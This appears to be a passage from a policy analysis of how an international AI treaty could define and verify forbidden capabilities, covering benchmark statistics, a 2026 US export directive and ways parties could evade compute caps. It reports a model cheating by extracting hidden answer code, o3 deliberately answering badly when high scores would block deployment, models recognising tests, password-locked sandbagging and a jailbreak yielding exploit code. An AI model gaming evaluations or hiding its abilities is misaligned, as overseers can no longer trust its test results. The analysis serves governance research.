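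### A general index instead of separate abilities

Drafters could avoid defining individual dangers by capping a model's overall ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In simplified form, it predicts a model's result on a benchmark as:

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI uses published benchmark results to estimate each model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores improve with ability. It estimates these together, so it can compare models that took different tests. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50% of the benchmark right.

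A treaty limit based on such an index wouldn't loosen as algorithms improved, both sides could check the arithmetic, and scores would give steady warning as models approached the limit. But the index could miss a specialised biology model, as a single FLOP cap can, and two models with the same score could differ widely in their ability to attack computers. No point on the scale marks where danger begins. Epoch AI also has to add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, and new data can shift earlier scores slightly. Such shifts matter little for research, but under a treaty they could make a developer's legal model illegal. An index would be better for choosing which models to test closely than for deciding which ones to ban.

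### Two American experiments in June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides whether a model meets that level after consulting other officials.

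Meeting the benchmark triggers only voluntary steps. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model and that a voluntary system has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

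Ten days later, the government stopped two models without using that process. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

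Lutnick didn't rely on the executive order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows the department to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence.

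Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) confirms that Lutnick named China and Russia among the countries of concern. The Commerce Department had not previously treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and since 2009 it had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

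On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

The US government's letter named models instead of defining a forbidden ability. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received no specific details of the government's concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw.

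How serious this was depends on what attackers could already do with other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, Fable 5 gave attackers no new ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and officials may have had other evidence. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, Representative Sam Liccardo and three other members of Congress asked whether the ability was unique to these models and whether his department had tested others against the same standard. The department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law didn't require one, according to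 S&P Global (2026).

The episode also raises a drafting problem that mostly doesn't arise with company thresholds. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If a treaty requires testing the model without safeguards, a ban would cover both. If it requires testing the product that users receive, Fable 5 might pass while Mythos 5 fails, but anyone who stole the weights could remove Fable 5's safeguards. A ban on possessing dangerous models therefore needs the first test, while a rule on public release could use the second.

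Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. The scale could help governments respond more consistently, but someone would still have to decide which score justifies taking a model away from its users.

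### Could a secret test bind another state?

It makes sense to keep test questions secret, because developers can train a model on published ones and a detailed cyber test might teach attackers something. But Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that when an intelligence agency holds a classified benchmark, outsiders cannot judge how officials use it.

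That objection would be almost decisive for another state. If only the NSA knew the threshold, China couldn't tell its companies how to comply or check whether American models faced the same standard. It would also have to hand its best models to a foreign intelligence service to find out whether they crossed the threshold. The Commerce Department could impose a private directive on Anthropic because Anthropic is an American company subject to American courts. But a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and few would accept a limit that another party could change without telling them.

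The parties could still keep a test secret from everyone else. They would publish the definition and the scoring rules, write a large pool of questions together, and draw some at random for each inspection. Each side would know what kinds of question to expect but not which questions its model would face. Writing the questions together would require the parties to share a good deal of knowledge about cyberattacks, which their intelligence services would probably resist. Mayer Brown suggests a more modest domestic improvement, in which the department publishes the technical parameters that concern it so that all developers can tell whether their models are affected.

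### One fixed line or several movable ones

The Chinese researcher Liu Chong argues against basing an agreement on any single fixed red line. Companies' experience with their own thresholds gives that view some support. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, partly because it kept finding that the wording didn't fit the models it was building. A single line also implies that everything just short of it is acceptable, even though testers can't accurately measure how close a model is to it. And a line about cyberattacks wouldn't stop a model that is dangerous in biology. Several graduated levels would give governments time to react before a model reached the most dangerous one.

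But graduated levels also make it easier for each government to argue that its own model belongs on a lower level. A bright line is easier to explain to the public, and a breach is harder to excuse as a technical disagreement. Governments can also commit to it before they know whose company will reach it first, when they have less reason to bend the wording. After the events of June, American developers had good reason to want a bright line, since Anthropic couldn't have known in advance that a jailbreak of this kind would make it lose both models.

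Drafters could combine approaches by putting a short prohibition in the treaty, such as a ban on models that can carry out a destructive cyberattack unaided, and leaving the target list, elicitation allowance and success rate to an annex that a technical panel updates. The prohibition would stay fixed while the test kept up with the technology. But the panel could weaken the prohibition by changing the annex. Anthropic called its May revision of CB-2 a clarification, yet a model could greatly help a team of experts without being able to replace the world's best specialists. A treaty should therefore make it easy to tighten the test and require the agreement of all the main parties to loosen it.

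## Can tests show in time that a model lacks a forbidden capability?

Under a ban on a capability, testers have to identify both the models that have it and the models that don't. Identifying the models that don't is harder, because a model that has the capability may still fail a test if the testers give it poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too little computation.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could break into and take over simulated networks. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office systems. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous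 AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Testers who see no successes can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

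p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The sample clause in the previous section banned models that succeed in at least 10% of attempts. Ten failures in a row wouldn't show that a model complies, because its true success rate could still be above 20%.

A few successes are also consistent with a wide range of true success rates. AISI's other network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The April version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts (95% confidence interval 7% to 65%) and the newer version in 6 of 10 (26% to 88%). If both versions had the same true rate, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. The newer version is probably better, since it also completed Cooling Tower, but these 20 attempts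 aren't enough to establish that. Both intervals include 50%, so if a treaty set its limit there, these results couldn't establish whether either version was above or below it.

Even a 10% limit on the success rate would be open to dispute. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% would succeed in at least three of ten attempts about 7% of the time, so the April result falls just short of 95% confidence that the model was over the limit.

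A rule that a model must fail every attempt can reject models that are within the limit. Suppose the limit is a 1% success rate and a model passes only if it fails 299 times in a row. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% would succeed at least once in 78% of such tests and be wrongly rejected. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts to tell the two rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way.

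The sample clause allows up to $1,000 per attempt, so 3,000 attempts would cost up to $3 million, which governments and large AI companies can afford. But more attempts at one network only improve the estimate for that network, and AISI had only two networks of this kind. Its larger collection of narrower cyber tasks included only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. If a model failed at six randomly chosen tasks, it might still be able to do 39% of the tasks they were drawn from.

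Repeating a test doesn't make up for giving the model too little computation, either. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its networks, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. On the narrower tasks, AISI set a cap of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and at the sixth as well without it. Three hundred attempts under the cap would have measured the model's success rate at 2.5 million tokens precisely, but wouldn't have shown that it could reliably solve the sixth task with more.

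AISI's test networks are also easier to attack than many real ones. They have no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Success in a test proves only that a model can do the task tested, so if a treaty forbids the ability to attack well-defended targets, the developer could argue that its model hasn't shown that ability.

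### One model, two verdicts

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

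METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

Suppose a treaty forbids models with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal if cheating counts as failure and illegal under either alternative. The right way to score cheating depends on what the ban is for. Cheating is weak evidence of whether a model can do honest research, but a model that breaks into the testers' software has shown some skill at hacking. METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol probably wasn't far ahead of other leading models. A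 rival government would be reluctant to rely on the developer's own scores.

The software around a model can affect a test result as much as the scoring does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. A program called a harness shows the model each position and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with a standard harness, which keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write down between moves. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its models to also keep the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The higher score cost about $19,000 to obtain, and the lower one about $26,000.

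OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Astra on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages when the history grew too long. Once OpenAI turned on settings that fixed both problems, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The test software had caused much of the model's apparent weakness.

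ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with its developer's own features. The two are easily confused. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site TNW, points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

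A ban should generally use the higher score, because anyone trying to exploit a dangerous ability will use the best software they can find. Inspectors would therefore need the developer's settings as well as their own harness. They still couldn't rule out that someone would build a better harness the following month.

Refusals can also change the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 questions on the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons. The experts' most common answers scored 80%, which served as the benchmark. Astra got 38 questions right, or 63%, but it refused or didn't fully answer another 16. OpenAI counts such responses as correct to get a cautious upper estimate, which raises the score to 90%. If Astra could have answered ten of those 16 correctly, it would have matched the experts' score.

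| Model and test | Lower result | Higher result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | 11.3 hours, cheating counted as failure | Over 270 hours, cheating counted as success | 24 hours (invented) |
| Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7%, standard harness | 99.9%, OpenAI's features | 80% (invented) |
| Astra, biological know-how | 63%, refusals counted as wrong | 90%, refusals counted as right | 80% (expert benchmark) |

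In each row, the model is legal under the lower result and illegal under the higher one. The uncertainty about refusals is the easiest to remove, because testers can use a version of the model trained not to refuse. Drafters could also settle the scoring rules and the harness in advance, so that nobody chooses them after seeing the result. They would still need a way to handle unexpected behaviour, such as a new form of cheating.

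### Models that recognise tests

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. This matters most for tests of *alignment*, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task looked like an alignment test, and that this affected how often it misbehaved.

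Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced these remarks to a stage of reinforcement learning meant to make o3 more capable. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model made such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. The model never said it was in an alignment test when it took capability tests, but it reasoned more about grading and oversight in both kinds of test.

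A model normally has no reason to do badly on a capability test, but a treaty could give it one, because a high score might lead to a ban. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a similar situation in which o3 learned that scoring above a certain level would stop its deployment. The released model showed misaligned behaviour, such as deliberately answering badly, in 10.8% of attempts, up from 1.7% near the end of the capability training. That rate wouldn't seriously distort a test with many attempts, since the model would still show its ability in most of them. But testers could wrongly clear a model that underperformed every time, even if its developer had acted honestly.

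In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Because the models were asked directly, the results don't show how often they consider whether they are being tested when unprompted, or act on it.

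The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a distinction between test prompts and real ones in the internal calculations of all six models it examined. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about the test so often.

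Apollo had similar doubts about Astra. According to OpenAI, the model's reasoning showed that it recognised the test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

Testers can make tests more realistic by replaying real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's use of AI and had Astra continue each one with simulated tools. When another model was shown a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Replaying work works well for everyday behaviour, but testers have few real examples of abilities such as building a weapon, so they must invent most of the situation.

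### Tests wear out

Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level cyber tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. AISI also tests models on two networks, which stopped being hard enough barely a month after a model first completed one. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed both, and AISI was building harder networks with active defences. On ARC-AGI-3, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% in July 2026 to 62.7% in September, using the standard harness both times.

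Once every leading model scores near 100% on a test, the test no longer shows which of them are close to a more dangerous ability. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four biology tests it uses for its High level because models may have reached the limit of what those tests can measure. It is replacing two of its three tests for the Critical level.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if a test becomes too easy, a replacement with tasks four times as long would last only about nine months. A treaty's technical panel would have to agree on new tests more than once a year, and each new test could determine whether one side's best model was legal. The panel should therefore agree on harder tests before anyone knows which models will fail them, and keep those tests in reserve.

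### Test scores and real effects

Some proposed limits concern what people can do with a model's help, such as a ban on models that significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. The most direct way to test for such help is an experiment with novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind so far.

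In one study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI models. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants received no scientific instructions and had to choose their own materials.

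Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6%). AI users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that the models gave at most a modest benefit.

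Leading models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, so a treaty based on test scores might have banned models that made little difference in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't recognise wrong answers or didn't know what to ask. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching.

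The trial doesn't show that the models lack the capability either. If a clause banned any model that doubles a novice's chance of success, the trial's result would be inconclusive, because the plausible range includes both no effect and a doubling. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. People with more practice at using AI, or with some training in biology, might also have gained more from the models.

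Speed is another problem. The trial ended in August 2025, but the results appeared in February 2026, after companies had released stronger models. The sample clause gave a panel 30 days to decide a doubtful case, which is too short for the laboratory work alone. Trials like this could show which written tests predict real effects, and inspectors could then rely on those tests for urgent decisions.

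### Testing comes after training

Inspectors can refuse to approve a training run because of its estimated FLOP, but they can't test a model before it exists. This is MIRI's main reason for preferring a compute limit, since a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once trained. A developer is also less likely to exceed a FLOP limit by accident than a capability limit.

The strength of this argument depends on which danger is the concern. If it is criminals misusing a model, the developer can secure the weights and test the model for weeks before giving anyone access, which leaves theft and misuse by staff as the main risks. If it is the model acting against its developer, even running it in a test could be dangerous. Some tests in 2026 caused intrusions into real organisations' systems.

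An early FLOP estimate also covers only the size of the run, so inspectors still have to guess what the model will be able to do.

Inspectors could test the copies of the weights that developers save during training. In the earlier example of a 130-day pre-training run, ten evenly spaced checks would come 13 days apart. If each check took three days, as Apollo's tests of Astra did, and training paused for each one, the checks would add 30 days. If training continued, the chips would finish almost a quarter of the next 13-day stage before the results arrived.

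A copy saved during pre-training also needs some post-training before testers can see what it can do. Abilities can change quickly during post-training, which takes only 20 days in the example, so inspectors would have to check more often then. Still, checks during training could allow a run to be stopped before the model becomes much more dangerous. If o3 is typical, copies from earlier in training may also be less likely to recognise a test.

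OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before it makes them available internally, and then restricts their use for a period before more staff can work with them. Other developers could adopt these checks even without a treaty. The checks limit what an untested model can do inside the company, but by then the weights exist and someone could steal them.

A developer can train several small models with the same methods and use their results to predict those of a larger one. MIRI's earlier objection was that this predicts loss, not abilities. Developers can extrapolate benchmark scores instead, but they then have to show that the benchmark reflects real ability. Hong and colleagues' results make that doubtful for biology.

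Forecasts of AI progress have been both too low and too high. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February, its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. In Hong and colleagues' trial, by contrast, experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the AI users to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

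A forecast for one developer's next model should be more accurate than these, because the developer knows its own methods and data. Inspectors could use such forecasts to decide which runs to watch closely, but they shouldn't accept a forecast, especially the developer's own, as proof that a model will stay below the limit.

**Safety margins.** An agreement could require developers to stop well short of the forbidden level, to allow for test errors and for progress between tests. The margin may need to be large. When METR counted cheating as failure, the top of its range for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 3.5 times its best estimate. AISI calculates from METR's data that time horizons on software tasks double every 4.2 months. If inspectors tested every three months and a developer's models improved at that rate, their time horizon would grow about 1.6-fold between tests. Allowing for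 both the test error and this growth would require a margin of almost sixfold.

If the treaty forbade a time horizon above 40 hours, developers would therefore have to stop at about seven hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours, would already be illegal. Allowing for the dispute over cheating as well would require a margin of at least 24-fold, which would lower the limit to under two hours and ban many models that nobody considers dangerous. A low FLOP cap has the same drawback, but inspectors can apply it before training begins.

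## How could a party obey the wording and still gain what was forbidden?

A developer acting in good faith can misjudge its own model. A party that wants a forbidden ability can also deliberately exploit whichever part of the wording or the testing is weakest, without needing a hidden facility. Under a compute cap, it can get more ability out of the FLOP the agreement allows, or misreport what its chips are doing. Under a capability limit, it only has to make a capable model look less capable while inspectors are testing it.

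### Dividing a training run

If a cap applies to each training run, developers can divide one project into several runs, each under the cap. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, leaves this possibility open. It forbids parties to split up chips to escape monitoring, but neither its definition of a training run nor its article on training counts linked runs together.

The draft caps post-training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP per run. DeepSeek probably used about eight times that on R1, so it could have split the work into eight runs. Inspectors have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP and would probably object before the eighth. But smaller runs need no approval, and a declared site with 1,000 H100s could reach the same total in 23 days with 80 runs of 10^22 FLOP.

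The obvious remedy is to include in each model's compute total all the training of the models it descends from, whoever did it. Developers would have to keep records of each model's ancestry, and inspectors would have to re-run some of the training to check that a supposedly new model hadn't started from an old one.

The EU counts this way only for the original developer. Other companies that modify the model have no provider's duties below the one-third threshold, and above it must document only their own changes, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Five companies could each add 30% of the original compute, bringing the total to 2.5 times the original, without any of them exceeding the threshold.

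Cloud companies could also add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the limit. Ansari describes a proposal for doing this without access to the customer's code or data. This method fails if the customer divides the work among several cloud companies that don't share their totals. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical check on the compute figures developers report.

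### Improving a model that predates the agreement

MIRI's draft counts any training of a pre-agreement model as post-training, so the 10^23 cap applies to it. How much a developer can gain within such a cap is disputed. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest that regulators ignore fine-tuning until it adds up to 15% of the original training compute. They consider a 2% fall in loss the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation, and calculate how much extra compute it takes:

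0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4% more

This leaves out the part of the loss that no training can remove. Including it would make the required increase larger, which suggests that 15% is a cautious figure for general ability.

It is much less cautious for particular skills. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved results on some tasks using only 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. A post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), adds anecdotal support. It reports that institutions have quickly changed models' capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute.

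Even MIRI's cap may be too loose for the largest old models. The cap of 10^23 FLOP is about 0.26% of the compute originally used to train Llama 3 405B, which is within the range where the cited method worked. A lower cap would block more of these gains, but it would also stop companies from adapting old models to harmless new uses.

Developers can also enlarge an old model by adding untrained weights and training the result. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train a model of that size from scratch. They propose lowering the threshold for such models to between a fifth and a half of the usual figure. That adjustment works only if the developer admits to reusing a model, so inspectors would again need records of which earlier models a new one was built from.

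### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is harder to limit, because the new model can start from random weights and have no recorded ancestor. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that distillation and similar techniques can cut training compute up to tenfold. In reinforcement learning experiments they cite, reusing an earlier system cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new system only had to match it, but by a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to do better. A party could therefore use distillation to spread an existing ability more easily than to create a new one.

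They propose that regulators either apply the rule to any model whose teacher was above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for models that learn from others. Either remedy might work if the threshold is a trigger, since a developer wrongly included would only have extra duties. If it is a cap, the first remedy could ban many ordinary models. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download, and public text increasingly contains output from such models.

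Inspectors could search a smaller model's training data for text from a stronger model. MIRI's draft would give them access to all the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, though developers would resist this to protect their secrets. A developer could still keep the stronger model secret and declare only the smaller one. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that catching this depends on whether regulators check models that companies never release.

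As Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). At MIRI's price of roughly a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, a developer could have used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP before the rule applied. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed the clause in March 2026. The amended law adopts California's definition, which does not include any reference to a teacher model's compute. The clause was removed too soon to provide evidence of how well it would have worked.

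### Moving work to inference

A developer can also train a smaller model and let it compute for longer on each problem. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^26. Further increases in inference compute usually help little, except in mathematics and coding, where developers can often check answers automatically.

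One rule would convert the extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the model's total. To apply it, inspectors would have to know how much compute each request used, across hundreds of models. The conversion rate is also rough, because it comes from experiments that weren't designed to measure it.

Pistillo and Villalobos think the cost of serving customers this way may make the loophole less serious. Their point applies to a company with millions of users, but much less to a government that wants one working cyberattack. The example model with 100 billion parameters could make a thousand attempts of a million tokens each in about 140 hours on a single H100.

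A party might also describe research as customer service. Lifland warns that a model running for outside customers could do AI research whose results go back to the company, or that a company could use a competitor's public model for its own research. Auditors who checked only which chips served customers would miss both. They would also need to trace where the outputs went, and customers would object to auditors reading their work.

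Random checks, such as Dean and Larsen's fortnightly sample of 30 projects, can catch persistent mislabelling if reviewers recognise it. If 1% of the projects classed as other work were really capabilities research and reviewers always noticed, one sample would have a 26% chance of exposing a false label, and a year of samples would have more than a 99% chance. If reviewers recognised only one false label in ten, the chance over a year would fall to 54%. Re-running the work wouldn't help much, because it confirms what a chip computed but not why.

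### Making a capable model pass the test

A developer subject to a capability limit can present a weakened version of its model, such as one made to answer badly or one that lacks some of its training. Inspectors can guard against a simple substitution by taking a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights they test and comparing it with the fingerprint of the weights in use. This takes few resources, but any change to the weights produces a new fingerprint, so the developer would need a new inspection after every update. The check also covers only the copies that inspectors can find.

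If the weakness is in the weights, testers can try to train it away. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested this in 2024 with models they had trained to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples of the task often restored the hidden ability without the password. But testers need to know what good work looks like, and for a new type of cyberattack or a biological weapon, they may have no safe examples to train on.

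**Known tests.** Developers can also prepare a model for questions they expect. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Researchers discovered this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The AI equivalent would be a model that fails the inspectors' cyber tasks but performs well in real attacks. Preparing for specific questions is less useful if the questions are secret and change with each inspection. But experts must keep writing new ones, and secret questions don't help if the model recognises tests in general. More realistic tests can only partly prevent that.

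A developer could show inspectors one version of a model and withhold a stronger one. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the technical body could demand saved copies from any monitored training run, including the final model. For that to work, inspectors must know which runs took place, so a capability limit also depends on records of how chips are used. Those records would be less useful for detecting small amounts of further training, which can turn an approved model into a forbidden one.

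**Stopping just below the limit.** A developer can pass the test honestly and add the missing ability later. To expose this, the sample clause lets testers train the model further, using up to 1% of its original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is 10^24 FLOP, which costs about a million dollars. The testers might create the forbidden ability in the process, so the test site would need protection against theft. If they fail to create it, they still can't rule out that the developer's staff would succeed with the same amount of compute.

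### A general ban on evasion

Drafters won't foresee every trick, so they might add a general rule, as the EU did in defining general-purpose models. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, so it also counts a model below its 10^23 FLOP threshold as general-purpose if the model is exceptionally good at a wide range of tasks. A developer gains little by stopping just short of the threshold. In a treaty, the same exception would require inspectors to judge capability, which a compute cap was supposed to avoid. A developer could also follow the cap and still have an illegal model.

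MIRI's draft instead presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is an attempt to create superintelligence, so accusers don't have to prove intent. But the presumption doesn't cover developers who stay within the limits.

The draft treaty provides a quick way to close new loopholes. The head of the technical body could change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Either country could reopen a loophole that benefited it by withholding approval. The draft also restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds. That restriction would probably slow law-abiding companies more than a government working in secret.

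### Which evasion leaves more evidence?

A site with 1,000 H100s could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, but it would use about 700 megawatt-hours of electricity and need staff to run it. A developer that weakens a model for a test may need only a few engineers and some time on chips it already operates legally. The physical evidence might be only an extra file, so inspectors would depend on internal messages, saved copies of the weights and employees willing to talk.

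Some ways around a compute cap leave as little evidence as ways around a capability limit. A party that uses more inference or learns from a stronger model may be doing nothing the agreement forbids. The difference in evidence between the two limits is greatest when a party carries out a large forbidden run and lies about it.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether inspectors could recognise such a run. Its detector is set to give a false alarm on 1% of simulated power records from sites without a large training run. If inspectors ran the detector once a month on each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, they could expect 40 to 159 false alarms a year. They could investigate that many, but they couldn't treat an alarm as proof. They would also have to recalibrate the detector for real sites using records they knew to be free of training, which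 the owners would usually supply.

Disguising a training run slows it down. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), several disguises cut the speed of fine-tuning four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters by 28% to 69%. If the same held for a large run, 29 days of training would take 40 to 94 days, giving inspectors more time to notice it. The experiments used much smaller models than a cap would target, so the slowdown at full scale could be quite different.

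A determined party would look for a disguise that inspectors hadn't seen before. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a detector against this strategy. Over five rounds, its researchers invented disguises, retrained the detector to recognise them, and looked for new weaknesses. They tested the detector on each of the resulting 20 families of disguise after training it on the other 19. This is a much better guide to treaty use than testing only on familiar disguises, but the same team designed both the disguises and the detector, and a government with its own chip designers might think of something different.

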